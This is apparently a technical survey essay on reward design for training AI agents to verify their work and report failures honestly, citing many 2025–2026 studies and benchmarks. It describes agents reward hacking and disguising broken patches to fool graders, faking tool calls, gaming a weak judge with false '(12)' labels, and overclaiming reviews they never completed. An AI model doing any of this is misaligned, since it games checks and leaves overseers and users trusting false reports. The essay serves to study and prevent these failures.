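A penalty for known failures discourages checking when used alone, but it can be a useful addition to a penalty for every false claim. Suppose the grader passes 70% of wrong work and the agent can repair half the faults it finds. With a penalty of 1.5 for every false claim, a wrong submission is worth 0.25 on average. That makes checking worthwhile for a bound reporter (V = +0.04), but a free reporter would still submit a patch it knew was broken.

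An extra penalty of 1 for a false claim made after the agent had seen the failure would change that, because such a claim would then earn −0.05. A free reporter would now report honestly, and its V would also be +0.04, compared with +0.085 without the extra penalty. The designer would get honest reports but a weaker incentive to check.

The alternative is to set the penalty for every false claim higher than 2.33. That gives a higher V, but it also increases the penalty on correct work that the grader rejects. Combining a false-claim penalty with separate grading of the report makes sense when the grader makes both kinds of error and the agent can repair many of its faults. The combination can't help when repair is impossible, because any false-claim penalty large enough to make checking worthwhile is then also large enough to make honest reporting worthwhile.

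### Learning to disguise a failure

Besides reporting a failure or claiming completion, the agent might learn to make wrong work harder to detect. Suppose it can disguise a broken patch so that the grader passes it 90% of the time instead of 70%. With a penalty of 4, an undisguised false claim earns −0.5 on average, an honest report earns 0, and a disguised false claim earns +0.5. The penalty therefore deters the false claims that are easiest to catch but leaves the agent with a reason to produce better-hidden ones.

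*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model of an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating or report that a task is impossible. When a monitor misses some concealed cheating, penalising the cheating it catches can lead the agent to switch from open to concealed cheating. This happens mainly on tasks the agent isn't confident it can solve. The same penalty can restore honest work on tasks where the agent is confident.

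Increasing the penalty widens the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. A larger penalty can still make concealed cheating unprofitable, but only if the monitor flags it more often than honest behaviour. In one of Hochberg's examples, the extra penalty must exceed 8.7 times the reward for solving the task. A designer can't work out the required size from the monitor's own records, because they don't include the cheating it missed.

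Hochberg's model is theoretical, and nobody has tested its predictions by training a language model. But a strong penalty can work when detection is good. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an accurate monitor and strong penalties to cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%.

Two measures that don't depend on catching the agent also help in the model. The designer can remove the reward for cheating, for example by fixing the tests that let it succeed, which lowers q. The designer can also reward honest reports that a task is impossible, but then has to check a sample of these reports, since otherwise the agent may learn to give up on tasks it could have solved.

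The order in which the penalty and the reward for reports are introduced also matters. When both were added together in Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network that handled all the tasks, reports had failed to replace concealed cheating by the end of about half the runs with the simplest training algorithm and all the runs with Adam, a more widely used one. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this failure in nearly all runs.

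Experiments with language models give another reason to start early. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that directly rewarding admissions of failure in coding tasks could increase them while the model still sometimes made them, but not once it had stopped, because there were then no admissions to reinforce.

*RLVP* (2026) turns similar concerns into a checklist for any penalty that a program can apply:

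- The penalty should be for a definite action, rather than for a lack of progress.
- The reward for finishing the task should remain the main incentive.
- The agent should earn credit for the action the designer wants instead.
- The agent should be able to find that action early in training, and it should be hard to fake.

A false claim of completion is a specific action that a designer can penalise, and an honest report is the obvious alternative to reward. Rewarding honest reports is difficult because an agent can easily earn that reward by reporting failure without trying the task.

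### A separate reward for the report

GRPO can also discourage honest reports by accident, because it gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. An admission of failure usually appears in a failed attempt, whose advantage is negative. Feng and colleagues trained small models mainly on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only success. In all 517 groups where this effect was possible, the training signal penalised the admission.

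In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this signal raised the disclosure rate by 19 percentage points on average. There was no clear change in three larger experiments with 15 to 20 pairs each. One likely reason is that a failed attempt with no admission gets the same negative advantage, so the two effects tend to cancel out. Shielding the report stops the task reward from acting on it directly, but does not reward the model for being honest.

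OpenAI's confessions method adds that reason. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has given its answer, a system message asks for a second output, the confession, which has three parts:

1. A list of the instructions and objectives, stated or implied, that the answer should have met.
2. An assessment of whether it met each of them.
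3. Any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way.

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score and the reward for the answer don't affect each other. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn a second one for admitting it cheated.

The confession judge can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be easier. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, the model still does better to tell the truth as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. This is likely when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong, because confirming one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

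They tested this by training a model with a weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the model confessed to them more often, eventually almost every time.

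On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess to it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model behaved well, so if it broke an instruction in a fifth of all cases, it didn't confess to 22% of its failures. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missing confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

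Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely to say plainly that its bad behaviour had caused it to miss an objective, but made little difference when it hadn't behaved badly. Results got worse on one test, where the model had a motive to do badly on purpose. Most of the apparent failures to confess on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

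These results are encouraging, but OpenAI used relatively little computation and data and describes the work as a proof of concept. The tests also tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, not to lie in its confession, so they are weaker evidence about a model that has learned to hide its failures in both.

### What a confession does to V

A confession lets a bound reporter admit separately that a patch is broken while still submitting it for the usual reward. In the worked example with a grader that passes 70% of wrong work, this raises the bound reporter's V from −0.122 to +0.004, the same as a free reporter's. If repair is impossible, V rises from −0.302 to −0.05.

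This works only if submitting the patch counts as attempting the task and the confession is part of the full report. An agent that refuses to submit a patch it knows is broken would still lose the 0.7 points.

An agent can confess only to what it knows, so a confession doesn't necessarily give it a reason to look for a fault. If it hasn't tested its patch, it can honestly write that it knows of no fault and ran no tests. Testing would give it more to say but wouldn't make the confession more honest, so V is still −0.05 when repair is impossible.

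The confession would encourage checking if the judge also lowered its score for missing a real fault. Let g be the probability that the judge notices the omission and u the reward the agent then loses. In the worked example this adds 0.36gu to V, so gu must exceed 0.14 for the check to be worthwhile. OpenAI's judge scores the accuracy of the model's assessment, so g may be above zero. But OpenAI points out that a designer who knew for certain that the model had broken a rule could penalize that directly. A judge that reliably spots faults the agent missed would be more useful grading the task itself.

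A confession also comes after the answer, too late for the agent to fix anything. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A designer who wants the agent to check its work before submitting still needs a sound grader or a well-chosen penalty.

Taking back the task reward from any attempt that confesses to a fault would turn the method into a penalty for known failures. V would go back to −0.302 when repair is impossible, and the agent would have an incentive to stop confessing. It would be safer to use the confessions to find tasks where several attempts passed the tests but confessed to the same fault, and to fix those tests before training on the tasks again.

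Separate rewards don't completely separate the two behaviours either, because the same model weights produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess could therefore affect how well it does its main task. It instead trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to report honestly, and switches it off while the model works. Training the adapter can't change how the model does the task, so it can't teach the model to check its work either.

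## Paying for the check or for the evidence it produces

The rewards so far depend on the agent's work or its report, not on whether it runs a check. A designer who finds that V is negative might reward checking directly, for example with a bonus whenever the agent runs a test before submitting.

But the agent can also earn this bonus with a test that could never fail. In the worked example with a sound grader and no possibility of repair, a real check has a V of −0.05, which a bonus of 0.1 raises to +0.05. A script that just prints "all tests passed" might reduce the reward by only 0.01, so with the bonus its V is +0.09, and training would favour the script over the real check.

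A bigger bonus doesn't help, because the agent gets it for either check. The real check is worth more than the empty one only if its V without the bonus is above −0.01, the empty check's value. If V is already positive, the agent doesn't need a bonus. So a flat bonus makes the real check the best choice only when V is between −0.01 and 0.

### What a flat bonus teaches

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) rewarded a coding agent both for solving the task and for completing each stage of its plan, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix. A language model judged some of these stages. In a short experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, the agent learned to satisfy the judge with what the researchers call "ritualistic" actions, such as printing text or repeating a harmless command. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model.

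The full method also penalizes steps that a program can recognize as empty, such as running the same command three times in a row, printing fixed text, waiting, and rerunning a command when nothing has changed. With these penalties the repetition almost disappeared, and the agent solved 56.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.4% without them. The penalties never add reward, so the agent can't exploit them to earn more. But they catch only crude cases, and a test that calls the new function and confirms only that it returns something would not be penalized.

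Experiments with other tools suggest that an agent can learn to use a tool more often without benefiting more from it. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a computer-use agent a bonus for calling text-based tools instead of clicking through screenshots. Its rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but its accuracy on new tasks didn't rise with it.

Giving the bonus only when the final answer is right doesn't change much either. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image-zooming tool. The bonus changed how often the models called the tool, but training still reduced the harm from using it more than it corrected the models' other mistakes. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a similar bonus quickly increased tool use, while accuracy rose only modestly,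 to 59.9%. This is roughly what the formula predicts. If correct work with any check earns 1.1 instead of 1, the reward for a repair rises by a tenth, and correct work still gets the bonus when the check is empty.

A temporary bonus can still help a model that never checks its work, since GRPO can't strengthen a behavior the model never tries. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in two stages, where the first rewards tool use and the second rewards only accuracy. The model still made about three to five tool calls per question in the second stage, whereas a model trained only for accuracy made about one. However, when the first stage rewarded every call, useful or not, many of the calls were redundant.

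### Paying for an input that breaks the program

A designer can reward what a test finds instead of the act of testing. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model called Arbiter to judge solutions to programming-contest problems. Arbiter can write and run its own tests but can't see the official ones. It then gives a verdict and, if it judges the program wrong, usually supplies code that generates an input on which the program should fail.

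The researchers first rewarded the model only for its verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could score well by rejecting nearly every program. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed at 56–58%.

They then moved most of the reward to the evidence. For a program that really is wrong, the payments are:

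| What Arbiter provides | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| Code that runs and generates an input | 0.05 |
| An input that the problem's rules allow | 0.10 |
| An input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The right type of failure | 0.05 |

If each correct verdict earns 1, an agent that rejects every program without testing it earns 0.85 on average. Under the new reward, an agent that rejects every program and supplies inputs that don't break any of them earns only about 0.2.

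Arbiter still gets the full point for accepting a correct program without evidence, because no single input can prove that a program is right. It also gets an extra 0.10 for a valid input that breaks a program the official tests had passed. This bonus is useful when a grader passes a lot of wrong work, since it rewards the model for finding faults that the grader misses.

Training raised the share of wrong programs that Arbiter could break from 40.6% to 62.7%. On a new set of contest programs, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the model accepted a wrong program. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left this penalty out of the final version.

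Penalizing length can discourage a model from searching for evidence, even when finding it is rewarded. When a length penalty applied throughout training, the median attempt fell from 10 turns to 7, and the share of wrong programs that the model could break fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The researchers therefore switched the penalty on and off during training.

### Charging less for a probe than for a wrong guess

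A judge can also run checks it doesn't need. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a computer-use agent had completed its task. The judge receives the agent's actions and latest screenshots. If they don't settle the question, it can send a second model, called the probe, to inspect the live computer, for example by opening a settings menu.

A reward for correct verdicts alone wouldn't teach the judge when to stop, because a correct verdict would earn the same with or without a probe. GRPO could normally compare several attempts from the same starting point, but probing changes the state of the computer, and rerunning the agent may not recreate it. Each state therefore allows only one attempt, and the reward itself has to show whether probing was worthwhile:

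| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge has probability P of being right without a probe and P′ with one, its expected rewards are 1.7P − 0.7 and P′ − 0.3. The value of the probe is the difference,

V = P′ − 1.7P + 0.4.

A probe that settles the question raises P′ to 1, so it is worth sending when P is below about 0.82. An empty probe leaves P′ equal to P, so it is worth sending only when P is below 0.57. Because the judge chooses between success and failure, its best guess is right at least half the time, so an empty probe is worth at most 0.05. A probe that settles a 50–50 question is worth 0.55. This schedule therefore encourages useful checks and gives little reward for useless ones.

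The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the tasks' own checking programs in 74.1% of cases, averaged over three sets of desktop, mobile and web tasks. Agreement was 69.6% for the same model without training and 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. The trained judge's probes also used 48–60% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4's. On the desktop tasks, the trained judge's agreement was 82.0% with probing and 74.1% without.

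Only part of this improvement comes from the reward. On the desktop tasks, imitating a stronger model raised agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a judge rewarded only for correctness, so we can't tell how much of the 2.6-point gain came from the different rewards for probing.

They then used the trained judge to grade a computer-use agent during training. The share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, compared with 45.7% when the untrained judge supplied the rewards. During this training, the trained judge probed 4.3% of the time, down from 5.7% for the untrained one, and wrongly failed fewer successful attempts.

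The same idea could work for an agent that decides whether to test its own patch, but the deduction should reflect the resources the test uses. A deduction of 0.3 makes sense when another model has to explore a computer, but it would be far too large for a unit test that takes a second.

### When an unchecked claim pays better than evidence

Rewarding evidence won't help if an unsupported claim earns a larger reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov studied how large the reward for evidence has to be. Their model reads a short Python function and either labels it correct or labels it buggy and gives a counterexample, an input on which the function should fail.

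The model receives a reward of b for the verdict "correct", whether or not the verdict is right. A counterexample earns r if it works and nothing if it doesn't. (Here b and r are rewards, not the probabilities they stood for earlier.) Half of the functions contain a bug. The reward doesn't run tests on functions that the model calls correct, so each bug stands for one that a real test suite would miss.

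Let f be the share of the model's counterexamples on buggy programs that work. In a GRPO group of n answers about a buggy program, suppose j answers call it correct and earn b each. The other n − j give a counterexample and earn fr on average. The group's expected average is

[jb + (n − j)fr]/n.

Subtracting this from each payment gives the expected advantages:

- For calling the program correct: (n − j)(b − fr)/n
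- For giving a counterexample: j(fr − b)/n

Both signs depend only on whether fr is greater than b. GRPO strengthens the search for counterexamples if it is and the unsupported claim if it isn't. The mix of answers in the group changes only the size of the effect. With b at 0.3 and f at 0.735, r has to be more than 0.41 for GRPO to strengthen the search. Honesty should therefore survive training when fr/b is above 1.

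### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions. Two used code models, and four used logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. In the puzzles, the unsupported claim is that the statement follows, and the evidence against it is a full list of everything that does follow. In two of the four puzzle conditions, the researchers first "sharpened" the model by training it with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists.

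The seventh condition used school maths problems and the familiar reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. Adding L to each reward gives b = L and r = 1 + L, so Chow's rule again gives the threshold. Here the unchecked claim is "I don't know", and a collapse means the model abstains on problems it could solve.

On the code and logic tasks, honesty is the share of buggy programs or statements that don't follow that the model identifies as such. On the maths problems, it is the share that the model answers. A run survived if honesty was at least 60% at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20%. The ratios in the table use the value of f before the run.

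| Condition | f before the run | Ratio at which every run collapsed | Ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
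| Abstention on school maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 was in a collapsed state when training ended. Three code runs, at ratios of 1.25 and 1.6, were still recovering at that point, which is why the last two columns differ so much for the code models.

The collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, so training had changed their claims much more than this ability. Before RL, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of the model trained on two-level proofs. After a collapse, the same classifier was given random pairs of statements, one that followed and one that didn't, and still ranked them in the right order 92–99% of the time.

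### Why evidence works better than a random payment

Honesty survived in some runs at ratios slightly below 1, where the simple comparison predicts a collapse. This is probably because f isn't fixed. A model rewarded for working counterexamples gets better at finding them, and honesty can survive if f rises enough before the model stops trying, which is the race in the paper's title.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained other models with a random reward. Each honest verdict received r with a probability equal to the starting value of f, whether or not its evidence was valid. The expected reward was therefore the same at the start, but better evidence did not increase it.

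At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level logic puzzles, all four models with the real checker became much less honest and then recovered, ending at 68–85%, while all four with the random payment collapsed. In the runs with the real checker, f rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Late in training, the models' evidence was valid about 12 percentage points more often than at the start, and about 11 of those points came from genuine improvement rather than from choosing easier puzzles.

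The researchers compared nine pairs of runs with ratios below 1. Five of the checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine runs with the random payment collapsed. When the ratio was already above 1, the models stayed honest even with the random payment.

The random reward is in effect a flat bonus for reporting a problem. A large enough bonus can keep the model reporting problems, but it doesn't teach the model to find better evidence. A designer who can verify the evidence should therefore do so, even when a reward that is easier to compute would give the same amount on average.

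### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The comparison between b and fr considers only the buggy programs. But the model also sees correct programs, on which "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to say it there makes the model say it more often on buggy programs too. With this effect included, honesty rises from the start only if roughly

fr/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures the pull from the correct programs. On both code models, 1 + κ was about 2.1 before training.

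Once the model gives the same verdict every time on a correct program, that program's group has no differences to learn from, so the pull fades and the original threshold of 1 applies. In a run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1, the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy should therefore fall before it recovers. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's share fell from 66% to zero, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

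When the researchers trained the Qwen model at the same ratio on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared. After ten steps, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set also contained correct programs. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy. A designer should therefore keep both kinds of program in the training set and not give up on a run just because honesty falls early. But if the model stops trying to find evidence, the run may never recover.

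### What happens when the evidence pays too much

The same effect works in the other direction if the reward for counterexamples is high enough. A model that learns to label buggy programs "buggy" then starts to label correct ones "buggy" too. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements on the starting models to predict that this would happen above a ratio of about 2.2, and they trained each code model once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3.

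| Model and ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen, ratio 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen, ratio 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi, before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi, ratio 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi, ratio 3 | 87% | 52% |

With equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the Qwen model's verdicts were right 76.5% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Phi's were right 72% and 69.5% of the time. An agent that judged its own patches this way would raise many false alarms, and might then break correct work or report it as unfinished.

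This ceiling leaves the designer a narrow range on code. Below about 2.1, honesty dips at first, and above about 2.2, the model starts marking correct programs as wrong. Accepting the dip is probably better, as long as the model keeps producing some counterexamples throughout.

### Paying generously and then cutting

Training raises f, so a lower reward r can be enough later in training than at the start. The researchers therefore suggest starting with fr/b above 1 and a real checker, measuring f again during training, and cutting r only if the new f would still keep fr/b above 1. The early period of higher r also gives the pull from the other class of items time to fade.

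They tried this on the two-level logic puzzles by training for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cutting r. Because f had risen to 0.87, the new ratio was 1.06 instead of the 0.95 it would have been with the original f, and the model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. Models trained with the lower r from the beginning dropped to 6–48% honest before recovering.

On the three-level puzzles, the generous phase used the sharpening reward, which is given only for valid proofs and lists. Three runs from the sharpened model then stayed at least 67% honest. With the same reward amount, the original model fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%.

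The checker matters in the generous phase too. When a random reward replaced the checker's for 100 steps, f did not rise, and the model's honesty fell to 29% after the cut before ending at 83%. So the rule for when to cut may be stricter than necessary, but following it avoids a risky dip.

The researchers didn't try the schedule on code, where a generous phase at a ratio of 3 would have taught the models to call correct programs buggy. A designer would have to start at a lower ratio, around 2, and monitor how the models judge correct programs.

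These results come from small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps. Every code run used a single random seed, as did many of the runs nearest the threshold, where different seeds could lead to different outcomes. The logic puzzles are artificial, the bugs are single changes to short functions, and the models couldn't run any code before answering. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that the division would move the threshold on the two-level puzzles from 1 to about 0.77, but they haven't tested this. The exact thresholds may therefore not carry over to a large coding agent, but measuring f and comparing fr with b before a long training run takes little effort.

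### Evidence against the agent's own work

Arbiter, the VeriCUA judge and the models in the last experiment all judged work they hadn't produced. Rewarding an agent for evidence of faults in its own work is riskier, because the agent can create the faults.

Suppose a designer gives the agent a credit of a for admitting failure only if it also supplies a test that its patch fails. The agent can meet this condition by submitting an empty patch and a test for the missing feature. In the example where repair is impossible, an honest attempt followed by a check earns 0.35 + 0.36a on average. The empty patch earns a, which is more when a is above 0.55. A credit that requires no evidence has the same upper limit.

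It is safer to have one model write the patch and another look for faults, as Tao and colleagues did in the Django example. If the designer rewards the second model for counterexamples and the first only for correct work, the first gains nothing by planting a fault.

The evidence can then help with the repair. Deng and colleagues used Arbiter to guide another model, GPT-OSS-120B, through the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the same submission limit, GPT-OSS-120B's expected score rose from 335 points with only the official judge's feedback to 385 with Arbiter, above the gold-medal threshold. This arrangement requires running Arbiter alongside GPT-OSS-120B, and it doesn't by itself teach GPT-OSS-120B to check its own work.

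## Testing whether the trained agent checks and reports what it finds

The formula for V predicts which way a reward pushes an agent, but its inputs are estimates, and it doesn't account for every way training can go wrong. A designer therefore also has to measure what the trained agent does.

Of two coding agents trained with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, one came to check its work more and the other less. In the Xiaomi run, Ye and colleagues found that the agent ran more distinct checks after its last edit as training went on. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model's test runs fell from 2.87 per attempt to 1.58, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. Tang, Tao and colleagues trained each configuration only once and haven't established the cause. The count of test runs also doesn't show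 whether the agent dropped useful tests or pointless ones.

More checking isn't always better. *CaPtain* (2026) describes an agent that operates a robot. Late in training, it still solved about 65% of its tasks, but its success rate under a stricter measure fell from about 60% to 44%. The agent kept measuring and comparing scenes it had already solved until it ran out of requests, instead of declaring the task finished. It still received a reward of 0.25 when it failed to finish, and the reward function capped the penalty for extra requests, so it had little incentive to stop.

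### Measuring four things separately

A designer should run the trained agent on a fixed set of tasks and save every version of its work, along with a log of its commands that the agent can't edit. In an investigation that Smyth and colleagues cite, the evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

Four measurements are then possible:

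1. How often the agent checks its work, and which version it checks.
2. How often the check is able to find the fault.
3. How often the agent repairs a fault it has found.
4. How often its final report agrees with the log.

The study of terminal agents described earlier made the first three of these measurements.

For the second measurement, the designer can rerun the agent's test on faulty code and on a corrected version. A useful test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected version. Tao and colleagues applied this standard to their test-writing agent, using the original code and the official fix. The agent's success rate was 22.2% before training, 39.6% after it had imitated examples and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. An agent could improve this much without changing how many tests it runs.

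*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* doesn't count a test as catching a fault if the test crashed because of an import error. If a task has no valid faulty version to test against, the result is missing rather than zero. An ordinary test stops at its first failed assertion, so finding out which assertions catch faults requires running them separately.

Comparing two trained agents is hard because they make different mistakes. The better agent may leave fewer faults that are harder to detect, so its detection rate could fall even if its tests have improved. The designer can give both agents the same unfinished drafts, some with planted faults to measure detection and repair, and some correct to measure false alarms. The designer should also measure detection on the agents' own mistakes, because an agent that misreads a task tends to repeat the misreading in its tests.

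### Comparing the report with the log

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that write code to control robots, and sorts their final reports by whether the claim matches the outcome. An overclaim is a report of success after a failed attempt, and an underclaim is a report of failure after a successful one. Attempts with no explicit claim go in a separate group.

Three of the agents falsely claimed success after 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Someone reading the reports needs to know instead what share of success claims are true. Calculated from the published counts, that share is 95%, 73% and 73%, respectively.

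Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, nearly always because it had reached a budget limit. Counting those attempts as honest would have made it look very reliable, which is why the separate group for missing claims matters. A penalty for false claims could also make an agent look more reliable than it is, by teaching it to say less.

### Reviews that skip files

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues released OverclaimBench, which compares what agents say about their reviews with what they read. They gave twelve models five tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release decision, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. Each task involved 100 to 519 files. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped their reviews.

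Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. That left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of a tool used by the agent or one of its helpers, so output showing only the filename didn't count.

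This criterion is lenient because reading a single line of a file counts as touching it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it had read less than half of the lines. The leniency makes a false accusation less likely, since an agent that fails the test has left at least one file completely unread.

Even so, 774 runs (67.9%) were incomplete. A language model compared the final report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files. It classified 409 reports as falsely claiming a complete review, 213 as not mentioning the gap and 152 as disclosing it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

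The labels were fairly stable. When the same model judged each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same label every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report made a false claim or only left something out.

The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each task, which connects the honesty of a report to the quality of the review:

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
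|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, didn't mention the gap | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that touched every file. But agents that admitted a gap missed defects most often, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where defects were harder to spot. A user who reads an honest report learns that defects may remain, but the report isn't evidence that the agent checked well.

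Most missed defects were in material the agent hadn't fully read. The agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in its tool output, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Some agents read a faulty proof and still approved it, restating the bad step in its correct form, as if they had recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking what was written.

A second experiment shows how a change in thoroughness can be mistaken for a change in honesty. The researchers ran six models 600 times with helpers forbidden and 600 times with helpers required. Requiring helpers cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and misleading reviews from 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which could make the agents look less honest. Many reviews that might have been misleading were now complete, so this share no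 longer included them. A comparison of two rewards should therefore give misleading reports as a share of both incomplete runs and all runs.

These percentages don't apply to agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

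### False reports in everyday work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that coding agents had made about their own work in real conversations with developers. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent overstated what it had achieved.

Many of these agents had done real work and run real checks. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for its host program, then assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Comparing a report with the log therefore means asking both whether the agent ran the check and whether the check supports the whole claim.

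The 339 claims can't show how often agents make false reports, because the researchers selected them for being false. They started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reports, then kept a case only if the user had challenged the claim and the agent had admitted the problem. This leaves out false claims that nobody noticed and those that the agent kept defending. The researchers also set aside 56 claims that they couldn't confirm or refute from the records.

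The selection probably also affects the 69.3%. A user will soon notice that a supposedly working feature is broken, but may never find out that an agent misreported a test.

Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This sample is a much better guide to how often reports contain unfaithful claims, although it covers only developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and some claims remained unresolved. The figure isn't comparable with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, because that percentage covers only incomplete reviews.

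Yang and colleagues also propose a test that a designer can run on the grader before training. The designer takes one finished piece of work and writes three reports on it: one accurate, one overstated and one so cautious that it denies real progress. All three should get the same score for the task, and the accurate one should get the highest score for the report. The cautious version matters because a grader that only checks for false claims can reward an agent for saying almost nothing. The grader in *EnvOpt*, which ignored the agent's report, would fail this test.

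### Can the behaviour reveal the reward?

Smyth and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for these results, which is that training rewarded the agents for appearing to finish. If a grader can't see which files an agent read, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims full coverage, and w would then be greater than a. They also cite OpenAI, which attributes false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its account is real evidence, but it covers only one model.

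Their other explanation is that the training tasks may have been short enough that the agent always did the work it reported. In that case, the reward would never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, even if the grader could catch every false claim. The difference would appear only later, on a task long enough to make skipping files attractive. To fix this, the designer would need to add long, tedious tasks to the training set, whereas fixing a weak grader requires better tests or a penalty.

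An agent's false claim to have read every file may also have causes that have little to do with reinforcement learning. The agent may lose track of which files it has opened, or it may have learned the phrase "I read all the files" from examples of human reports.

The results also don't show that rewarding honesty fails. OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but we can't know whether the reward helped without comparing them to a version trained without it. The training also may not have carried over, because discovering that a task is impossible is different from stopping before reading all the files.

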